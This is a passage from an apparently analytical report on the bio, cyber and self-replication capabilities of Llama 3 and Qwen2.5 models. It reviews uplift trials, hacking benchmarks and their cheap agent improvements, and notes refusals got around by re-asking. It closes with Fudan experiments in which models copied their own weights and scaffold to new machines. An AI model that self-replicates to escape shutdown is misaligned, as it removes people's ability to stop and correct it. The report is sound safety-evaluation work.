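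LAB-Bench tests a wider range of research skills. *K-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing models with real requests from scientists, describes it as covering reasoning about the literature, understanding laboratory procedures, working with genetic sequences and interpreting figures. A successor, LABBench2, replaces multiple choice with written answers in more realistic settings. *K-Bench* describes both tests but gives no scores for either model family.

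LAB-Bench and BioLP-bench were both introduced in 2024, so their papers may include results for some Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 models. Most starting models would still have no score if only one size was tested, and the Coder model would need its own test.

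## Biological help beyond question sets: expert dialogues and laboratory trials

Question sets can't show whether a model could guide someone through a long experiment, but two other methods come closer. Some researchers have held long conversations with models and judged the advice, and one group gave novices real laboratory tasks with and without AI help.

Two researchers at RAND concluded that Llama 3.1 405B and two other models from 2024 could already guide people in developing a biological weapon. A laboratory trial of stronger models, published in February 2026, found no significant gain. These results seem to contradict each other partly because the studies measured different things, but the studies also reached different conclusions about how good the models' advice is.

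### RAND's dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, describe dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their test case was recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which they consider applicable to other viruses. They judged the models' instructions accurate and concluded that these models could already guide a motivated user. In their summary, they assess the three models together and don't say whether Llama, the only open-weight one, did better or worse.

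In their June 2025 working paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey argue that the benchmarks in existing safety assessments overlook how AI could help both beginners and people who already have some skill. They also think assessors rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If making a biological weapon requires a lot of it, a model that can only write text should be of limited use to a beginner.

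Peppin and colleagues rely partly on this idea when they argue that planning is only one part of an attack. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the laboratory skills and access to materials needed for the rest.

In their reply, Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only if people can't easily articulate it, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia. They break down what others call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities, or "elements of success," such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a model could describe many of them in words.

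Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, but he learned the chemistry from online sources, solved unexpected problems and wrote down what he had done. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory work needed for animal viruses. They also cite earlier efforts to document how to construct viruses as evidence that text can convey such tasks.

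The example shows that someone without training can sometimes do difficult technical work alone, but not how often this happens, because people who tried and gave up rarely leave a record. It is also weak evidence about AI, since he succeeded with the internet of 2011. If a determined person can learn the skills without a model, the barrier is lower than many people assume, but the model may also add less risk.

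In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, also warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. This is informed opinion, and it is more about how difficult the work is than how useful any particular model is.

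Other experts put more weight on what happens when an experiment fails. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells. The article adds that textbooks alone can't teach someone to work out what went wrong and fix it. Brent and McKelvey could answer that a model, unlike a textbook, can respond to a description of the failure, though whether it responds correctly would have to be tested.

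### What a dialogue can show

A dialogue can show that a model is able to give certain advice, which is enough to refute a claim that the model lacks the knowledge or that the knowledge cannot be put into words. A dialogue is also closer to real use than a multiple-choice test, because the model has to produce the advice itself and answer follow-up questions.

Brent and McKelvey's title claims an increase in risk, but they could not measure one because they had no control group using only the internet. No one followed the instructions in a laboratory either.

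The result also depends on who asks the questions. As a molecular biologist, Brent knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, whereas a novice may miss an error and build the next step on it.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a project involves 20 decisions, the model advises correctly on each with probability *q*, and the user catches a share *c* of its mistakes. If any uncaught mistake ruins the project and the decisions are independent, the chance of success is

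(*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*)^20.

| Accuracy of each piece of advice | User catches no mistakes | User catches half | User catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 12% | 67% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |

These numbers are invented, and they understate the chances of someone who can try again after a failure. Still, with a model that is right 80% of the time, an expert could succeed in most attempts and a novice in almost none. A model could therefore produce a dialogue that looks convincing to an expert but give a novice very little help.

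AI companies have made a similar objection to other expert dialogues. A chatbot's answers alarmed David Relman, a Stanford biosecurity expert whom an AI company had hired to test it. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* reports that a manager at Anthropic replied to such concerns that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act. OpenAI also denied that this kind of expert testing meaningfully increases anyone's ability to cause harm.

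The distinction is sound, even though both companies have an interest in playing down the danger, but it doesn't justify ignoring the dialogues. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

### Novices in a real laboratory

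*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) included a control group and laboratory work, both of which the dialogues lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76).

The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all stronger than Llama 3. The companies' safety classifiers were off. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups.

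Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave participants goals but no procedures, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

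The main outcome was completing the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are compatible with effects ranging from a cut of about three-quarters in the completion rate to more than a doubling.

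The trial had little statistical power because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the rate they observed in the internet group, they estimate the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

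The results for growing cells were more favourable to the models. In this task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without them (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, the difference was larger, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons and tested only for an improvement. Testing for harm as well would roughly double the p-values.

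Participants with models also got further before they stopped. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher with models than without. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. They still suggest that models helped people get started, which the completion rate would not show.

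To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI help would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes 1, which would mean no effect. The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%.

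The researchers estimate a 1.32-fold gain for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A 1.42-fold gain on each of three tasks would multiply to about 2.9 for the whole sequence if the tasks were independent, but the data don't support compounding on that scale. Based on this trial, these models probably helped novices a little and probably didn't make them several times as successful.

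That conclusion applies to the conditions of the trial, in which the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to carry out a complete project. An attacker would have more to do, but might also have longer than eight weeks or more skill with AI. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

### Why the novices failed

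The trial doesn't clearly favour either side of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Growing cells takes manual skill and visual judgement, so the researchers expected novices to find it hard. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher. This supports Brent and McKelvey's view that lack of hands-on experience is a weak barrier, although for these people the internet was enough to overcome it.

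Assembling DNA went much worse. Part of the problem was that the models frequently got wrong which DNA fragments and chemicals to use, which is knowledge that people can easily put into words. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

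Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reached a similar conclusion in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), after they and a colleague re-examined the participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. If wrong advice was a major cause of failure, a trial with newer models might find a larger effect.

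The novices may also have used the models poorly. About 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have helped.

### Where the findings conflict

The main studies differ in who used the models and what counted as success.

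| Evidence | Who used the models | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brent and McKelvey | The researchers | Nothing | Accuracy of the guidance | Judged accurate |
| Trials reviewed by Peppin and colleagues | People with varied expertise | Internet | Quality of written attack plans | No significant gain in the two trials that clearly reported significance |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Novices | Internet | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | About 5% without models, over 17% with them |
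| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Internet | Completion of the core laboratory sequence | 6.6% without models, 5.2% with them |

Several of these results are compatible. A model can give an expert accurate guidance and still add little to a novice's attack plan, because the internet already contains much of the same information. It can also help a novice answer questions without helping much with laboratory work.

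One result in the study of computer-based tasks fits this explanation. Novices with models did better than those without in seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology task for which the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper. Participants without models scored 0.582 and those with them 0.534, not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that the paper removed the need to search the literature, where a model would have helped most. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and some models refused to help, so the result is only weak evidence for the explanation.

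The conflict over the quality of the advice is harder to explain. Brent and McKelvey found that three models from 2024 gave accurate advice, while Rodriguez and colleagues found that stronger models from 2025 frequently gave novices wrong advice on similar laboratory work. This could be because experts ask better questions or because the tasks differed. Researchers could test this by having experts and novices ask the same model for help with the same harmless task, then grading every answer without knowing who had asked.

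Peppin and colleagues treat the absence of significant gains in the trials as evidence of little added risk, while Brent and McKelvey treat accurate guidance in the dialogues as evidence of increased risk. Both inferences go beyond the data, since the trials were small and the dialogues had no baseline.

Llama 3 is unlikely to give novices a large benefit, since stronger models gave them at most a modest one under favourable conditions in the laboratory trial. The trial is much weaker evidence about people with some training, who could catch more of a model's mistakes. Brent and McKelvey specifically warn about this group. Meta's attack-planning trial included people with moderate skill, but it tested written plans, not laboratory work.

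### The missing evidence on Qwen2.5

Neither the dialogues nor the laboratory trial used a Qwen2.5 model. Brent and McKelvey chose one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, and Hong and colleagues blocked every model that didn't come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Peppin and colleagues' table doesn't list a Qwen model for any trial either.

Automated grading could fill part of the gap at lower cost. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, had 11 language models write instructions for common laboratory techniques and scored the instructions with an automated grader. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest, and scores rose with general reasoning ability. In preliminary checks, the grader agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, though the researchers say its accuracy needs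 more rigorous study.

Such a test needs no participants, so it could cover every size of Qwen2.5 and the misaligned checkpoints made from them. Judging by its general scores, Qwen2.5-32B could probably write relevant instructions for common techniques, but only a test would show how often those instructions contain mistakes that a novice would miss.

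## Hacking tasks run by outside researchers

Hacking is easier to test directly than biology because a model can attempt a practice break-in on an isolated computer, and a program can check whether it worked. Outside researchers have tested several Llama and Qwen models this way. Their most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the model Betley and colleagues used to train their best-known misaligned checkpoint.

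In a single attempt, this model solves more than half of a set of tasks written for high school students, but at most a tenth of the tasks in two harder sets. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised the model's score on the high school tasks by more than 40% with less than $36 of computing. It is much less clear that anyone could do the same on the harder tasks, and the best current open models are far ahead of this one.

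### Three sets of tasks

Wei and colleagues used three public sets of capture-the-flag tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Where the tasks come from | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF | 100 | picoCTF, an online competition | High school |
| NYU CTF | 200 | A yearly competition at New York University | University |
| Cybench | 40 | Four competitions from 2022 to 2024 | Professional |

In each task, the model gets a description and usually some files, such as an encrypted message or the code of a flawed website. It types commands, reads the output and submits the hidden string.

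The InterCode tasks are easy. The people who assembled them solved them in an average of only 3.5 minutes each, according to *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). *Cybench* rates its own tasks by how long the first human team took to solve each one in competition, and those times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

Wei and colleagues dropped ten InterCode tasks that no text-only model could solve, for instance because a server had gone offline or the hidden string was in an image. Of the remaining 90, they used 54 to develop improvements and kept 36 for the final test. Their agent scaffold let the model run commands and check possible answers for up to 20 rounds, and they removed the option of giving up.

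### How researchers count several attempts

The simple formula for pass@k given earlier requires the true success rate *p*, which researchers can only estimate. Wei and colleagues ran each task 12 times and used a formula based on the number of successes. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, then

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* runs picked at random from the *n* are all failures. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

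If a model solves a task in 3 of 12 runs, its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or 84%. With the same 25% estimate, the simple formula would give only 76%. Researchers prefer the formula based on counts because the simple one gives answers that are too low on average when *p* is an estimate.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct had an average pass@1 of 0.58 on the 36 test tasks. It solved about 81% of them within ten attempts, whereas a model with a 58% chance on every task would solve practically all of them. The model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and more attempts help little with the tasks it almost never solves.

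### Five ways to improve the agent

Someone who downloads a model can also change how it works. Wei and colleagues tried five kinds of change, with no outside help from a person or a stronger model:

- **More attempts:** run the agent again from the beginning until it succeeds.
- **Longer attempts:** allow more rounds of commands before stopping.
- **Revised instructions:** after each failure, have the model write advice for its next attempt.
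- **Self-training:** train the model on its own successful runs.
- **Revised workflow:** have the model redesign the steps that the agent follows.

The next table converts their counts of failed tasks into the average number solved.

| Change | Tasks solved before, out of 36 | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts (from 1 to 10) | 20.9 | 29.0 |
| Longer attempts (from 10 to 30 rounds) | 17.3 | 20.9 |
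| Revised instructions (10 attempts in all) | 19.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-training (5 passes through the data) | 19.8 | 19.2 |
| Revised workflow (2 revisions) | 19.8 | 22.8 |

The starting numbers for 20-round attempts differ slightly (19.8 and 20.9), probably because they come from different sets of runs.

To compare the methods fairly, Wei and colleagues gave each one 8 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, at a cost of under $36. This allowed 33 ordinary attempts or 15 attempts with revised instructions. Revised instructions did best, raising the score by more than 40%, from 0.58 to above 0.81. But the table shows that trying again was nearly as good over ten attempts, so an attacker would not need a clever method to get most of the benefit.

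The evidence on self-training is mixed. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 successful runs from the development tasks. They report that after five passes through these runs, the model did better on the test tasks for every number of attempts they tried. But their failure counts show no gain, with 19.2 tasks solved after training compared with 19.8 before. Ten passes made the model's attempts less varied, so it gained less from repeated tries. It also got stuck repeating one command about twice as often.

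The evidence is better that training on successful runs works with more data and stronger teachers. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, collected 486 successful runs from two larger models and trained Qwen3 models on them, which raised scores by up to 9.9 percentage points over strong baselines. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9% of the tasks across the same three benchmarks with one attempt at each.

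Wei and colleagues allowed no human help, so that any gain would come from the model itself. A real attacker could look things up or give the model hints. When Zhuo and colleagues gave models published solutions to matching tasks, with the answers blanked out, the success rate rose by as much as 64%. The improvement that Wei and colleagues got for $36 is therefore not an upper limit for someone with some knowledge of hacking.

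### Why repeated attempts need a target that can be reset

Most of the improvement came from trying more than once, which only works if a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged. An attacker looking for a flaw in a program can copy it to their own computer and retry as often as they like, but guessing passwords on a company's login page may lock the account after a few mistakes.

Wei and colleagues call the two situations non-stateful and stateful. In a stateful one, they assume that the attacker gets a single attempt, so the relevant score is pass@1. Many real targets fall somewhere in between. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure gets the attacker locked out with probability *b*. The chance of success within ten attempts is then

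*p*(1 − *r*^10) / (1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

The table uses an invented success rate of 10% per attempt.

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Chance of success within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even moderately alert defenders can therefore remove most of the benefit an attacker gets from repeated attempts. Alertness protects them less when many targets are nearly identical, because the attacker can move on to the next one after a failure.

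The attacker can also practise first. Wei and colleagues describe someone who studies a target, builds a copy of it, improves the agent on the copy and then attacks the real system once. This attacker can use self-training, revised workflows and longer attempts, but these helped much less than repetition. The revised workflow, for example, added three tasks out of 36. Preparation also takes more computing because the attacker has to test each version of the agent many times.

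Repeated attempts look especially useful in capture-the-flag tasks because capturing a flag immediately confirms success. Wei and colleagues argue that real hacking often provides similar confirmation, since attackers can usually tell when they have gained access or decrypted a file. This is a good reason to expect repeated attempts to work better for hacking than for a biology experiment, where an error may go unnoticed for weeks.

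### Results on the harder tasks

The improvement of more than 40% comes entirely from the high school tasks. On NYU CTF, the same model solved an average of 6.5 out of 200 tasks per attempt, and on Cybench it solved 2.6 out of 40. Allowing 30 rounds instead of 20 barely changed these averages, to 6.8 and 2.5. Wei and colleagues report that repeated attempts improved scores on all three benchmarks, but they tested the other three methods only on InterCode. A 40% gain on Cybench would mean solving only about one more task.

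Some Cybench failures had little to do with hacking. In each attempt, about 11 of the 37 failed tasks ended because the model's output did not follow the format the scaffold required. On InterCode, the revised workflow eliminated this kind of failure, but the model then ran out of rounds more often, which suggests that it could not have solved some of those tasks anyway. A better scaffold would probably raise the Cybench score somewhat without making the hardest tasks solvable.

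The next table adds results from other groups. All of them are for a single attempt without hints.

| Model | Benchmark | Scaffold and maximum rounds | Tasks solved | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | InterCode CTF (36 tasks) | NYU CTF agent, 20 | 58% | Wei and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | InterCode CTF (91 tasks) | EnIGMA+, 40 | 68.1% | Zhuo and colleagues |
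| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | NYU CTF (200 tasks) | NYU CTF agent, 20 | 3.3% | Wei and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | NYU CTF (192 tasks) | EnIGMA+, 40 | 4.7% | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Cybench | NYU CTF agent, 20 | 6.5% | Wei and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Cybench | EnIGMA+, 40 | 10.0% | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Cybench | Structured bash agent, 15 | 7.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
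| Llama 3 70B Chat | Cybench | Structured bash agent, 15 | 5.0% | Zhang and colleagues |

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct scored higher on all three benchmarks with EnIGMA+, a scaffold that has debugging tools and allows twice as many rounds. The two groups used slightly different sets of InterCode and NYU CTF tasks, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference.

Surprisingly, the model did better on Cybench, which is set at a professional level, than on the university tasks in NYU CTF. The mix of subjects may be one reason. According to Zhuo and colleagues' breakdown, almost half of the NYU CTF tasks involve analysing compiled programs or exploiting flaws in them, compared with a fifth of the Cybench tasks. Cybench also includes some quick tasks, which may have helped.

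### How the two families compare

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 405B had similar scores on Cybench, although the Llama model has more than twelve times as many parameters. (Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 405B also had nearly equal scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.) The Cybench results can't show which of the two models is better at hacking, because they are based on too few tasks. The Llama model's 7.5% is three of the 40 tasks. If those 40 are a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 20%.

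These tasks are more informative about what the models can't do than about what they can. Neither Llama model solved a task that had taken the first human team longer than 9 minutes. None of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved a task that had taken that team longer than 11 minutes without help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, solved seven tasks.

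Zhang and colleagues also divided each task into smaller questions that led the model towards the solution. With this help, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model, found the hidden string in 15% of the tasks, twice as many as before. A skilled person who plans the attack and leaves the individual steps to the model might therefore get more from it than the single-attempt scores suggest. Meta's trial did not find such a benefit for its experts, but they had only a chat window and an hour.

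*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) covers Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, two common starting models that Zhang and colleagues did not test, along with Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2 72B. Its 15 tasks together include every main category in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods, and range from scanning a network to taking over another user's connection. The researchers wrote new tasks so that models could not have memorised the solutions, and they kept four of the tasks private.

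The researchers ran each model at least ten times per task with each agent setup, and counted a task as within the model's ability if any run succeeded. This rule is generous, but it suits a test of what an attacker could achieve. Larger Llama models generally did better than smaller ones, and the smaller open models failed most tasks. The paper's text does not give the number of tasks each Llama model solved.

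*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* found that Llama 3.1 405B's success rate changed markedly depending on whether it had to write its commands in XML, Markdown or JSON format. For GPT-4o, the difference between XML and JSON was 24.7 percentage points. Qwen 2 72B was more consistent across formats. A low score in one format may therefore reflect a poor match between model and scaffold.

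### Whether the models remember the solutions

Competitors often publish their solutions after a competition, so a model's training data may include them. *CTFusion* (2026) compares NYU CTF with five live competitions, for which no solutions have been published yet. The scores are averages over several agents and prompts, with three attempts per task.

| Model | NYU CTF | Live competitions |
|---|---|---|
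| GPT-4.1 | 16.94% | 7.10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.00% | 6.25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.39% | 5.11% |

All three models did more than twice as well on the old tasks as on the live ones. The live tasks may have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole difference. But Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier result that also suggests memory plays a part. A Claude 3 model beat the median human score on the 2022 finals of the NYU competition but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended.

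Remembered solutions could affect the comparison between the two families. Nearly half of the Cybench tasks came out after December 2023, when the main training data for Llama 3.1 ends. Zhang and colleagues found that, for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost all successful runs were on tasks newer than the model's training data. Memory therefore probably contributed little to the Llama scores. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on a very large amount of public code and released it in November 2024, after all four competitions that supplied the tasks. Its Cybench scores could include a few remembered solutions, and because it solved only three or four tasks, even one would change its score noticeably.

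For the same reason, the InterCode score of 58% is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar target. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) shows how quickly scores on this benchmark rose. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in the original InterCode study in 2023, and a later agent solved 72. By December 2024, simple agents had done so well that the paper described the benchmark as saturated and recommended moving on to harder ones.

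### From the starting model to the checkpoint

Wei and colleagues tested the model that Alibaba released, not the checkpoint that Betley and colleagues trained from it. Training on insecure code could raise or lower the result. It might make the model more likely to spot common security flaws, but it might also lead the model to write faulty scripts for its own attack or follow the scaffold's format less reliably. Format errors already caused many of the failures on Cybench.

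Researchers could cheaply test whether the training had much effect on skill at the 36 InterCode hacking tasks by running the original model and the checkpoint with the same scaffold. Wei and colleagues needed 1.12 GPU-hours to evaluate their retrained model on these tasks, which comes to about $5 at the price they assumed. Cybench would be a better test of serious hacking ability, but so few of its tasks are solved that researchers would need many runs to detect a change.

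Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into raising the model's score. Wei and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and reporting that it has stopped. Meta did not include this check in its 85 runs of the autonomous attack.

### The gap to current models

Newer Llama and Qwen models do better on Cybench, but the published scores exaggerate the difference because the newer models were given more attempts. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 17.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, 25.0% for Qwen3-Coder and 27.5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with ten attempts per task, while the scores above for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are for one attempt.

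The number of attempts could in principle explain all of the progress. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's pass@10 on Cybench could be anywhere from 6.5%, if it always solved the same few tasks, to 49%, if it had the same 6.5% chance on every task (1 − 0.935^10). It is probably much closer to 6.5%, because tasks differ so much in difficulty, but comparing 6.5% with 25.0% still doesn't show how far Qwen3-Coder has improved.

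The newest open models are clearly much better at hacking than Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that usually require ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

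AISI also tested whether the models could attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. It also matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. One run cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

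AISI's comparison includes no Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 model, so it doesn't give an exact measure of the gap between those models and GLM-5.2, but the difference in tasks gives a rough idea. Llama 3.1 405B solved no Cybench task that took the first human team more than 9 minutes, and every exploit it tried in Meta's own test failed. GLM-5.2, released 23 months later, completes about a third of an attack that would take an expert most of the evenings in a working week, or longer.

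The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which tends to understate their abilities. The models rarely refused. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and AISI got around this by asking again.

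Closed models have advanced even further. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete only apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 but first completed expert-level ones in 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in 2026 GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 has since overtaken GLM-5.2 among open models but remains well behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws in Chrome. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

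A checkpoint made from Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 is therefore a poor choice for an attacker. GLM-5.2 is also free to download, is far more capable, and rarely refuses.

Newer models have helped beginners too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research with human participants in which both novices and more technical users found the harder capture-the-flag tasks very difficult when they had only 2025 chatbots. RAND found that publicly available agents have since put some of these tasks within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Meta's novices had only a chat window, so their results with Llama 3 are a poor guide to what a novice can do with a current agent. RAND adds that AI also helps defenders, which capture-the-flag tasks do not measure.

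## Self-replication experiments on Llama and Qwen models

An AI system self-replicates when it makes a running copy of itself without human help. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that Llama 3.1 70B did this in five of ten trials and Qwen2.5-72B in nine of ten. In March 2025, the same group tested 32 models for *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), and 11 succeeded at least once. The successful models include Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, both common starting models for misalignment experiments.

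These results show that the models can complete a long technical task on their own. They are much weaker evidence that a model could survive on the open internet, because the researchers supplied the machine and the credentials, and nobody tried to stop the copying.

### Why copying matters more for a misaligned model

The trials with people measured what someone could do with a model's help. The danger of self-replication is that a model might copy itself when nobody wants it to, so that shutting down the original would no longer stop the model. Self-replication adds almost nothing to what a person can do, since anyone can already download a copy of Qwen2.5.

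Misalignment therefore affects this risk more directly than it affects the risk of misuse. An obedient model that can copy itself is dangerous mainly if someone tells it to do so, whereas a misaligned checkpoint might copy itself without being told to. However, none of the checkpoints described earlier was trained to pursue self-replication. In a passage that Pan and colleagues quote, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argues that misaligned agents can do only limited harm while people can easily catch them and shut them down, and that replication could remove this limit.

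### What the models had to do

In the first study, each model ran in an agent scaffold that let it enter commands. Its working folder held all its components, including its weights, the scaffold's code and a script for starting the model. Pan and colleagues told each model to replicate itself on the same computer, without further directions. In the published log of one run, the scaffold sends the model a reminder after each step to "NEVER give up until you finish the task". A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

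Neither model refused in any trial. In three of its ten trials, Llama 3.1 70B did not work out how to make a copy. In one failed trial, the model identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down the one running it, which ended the attempt.

The second study used a harder task with four milestones:

1. **Access:** log in to an authentication service and obtain a second machine.
2. **Transfer:** move the weights and the scaffold's code to it.
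3. **Model:** install the necessary software and start the model there.
4. **Agent:** start the scaffold, so that the copy can accept tasks.

Pan and colleagues gave the models the address of the service and working credentials. The second machine was a container, an isolated environment on the same physical server, with its own AI chip and basic software. The researchers deliberately left some packages off the list of required software, so the model had to identify the missing ones. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours, and smaller models had 40 minutes. At the end, a tester sent the copy a greeting to check that it responded.

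### The success rates

The table gives the results that the two papers state or imply for Llama and Qwen models. The intervals are exact 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate.

| Model | Study | Successes in ten trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | First | 5 | 19% to 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | First | 9 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Second | 3 | 7% to 65% |
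| Qwen2.5-32B | Second | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Second | At least 7 (highest rate in the study) | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Second | At least 1 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Second | At least 1 | – |

Pan and colleagues report how many steps a successful attempt took for each of the last two models, so each model must have succeeded at least once. The second study also covered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but it gives their success rates only as points on a chart.

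Ten trials are too few for a precise estimate, so the intervals are wide. The ranking of the models is also uncertain. If Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B had the same true rate, a difference as large as nine against five would still occur about 14% of the time (Fisher's exact test). For seven against three, the figure is 18%.

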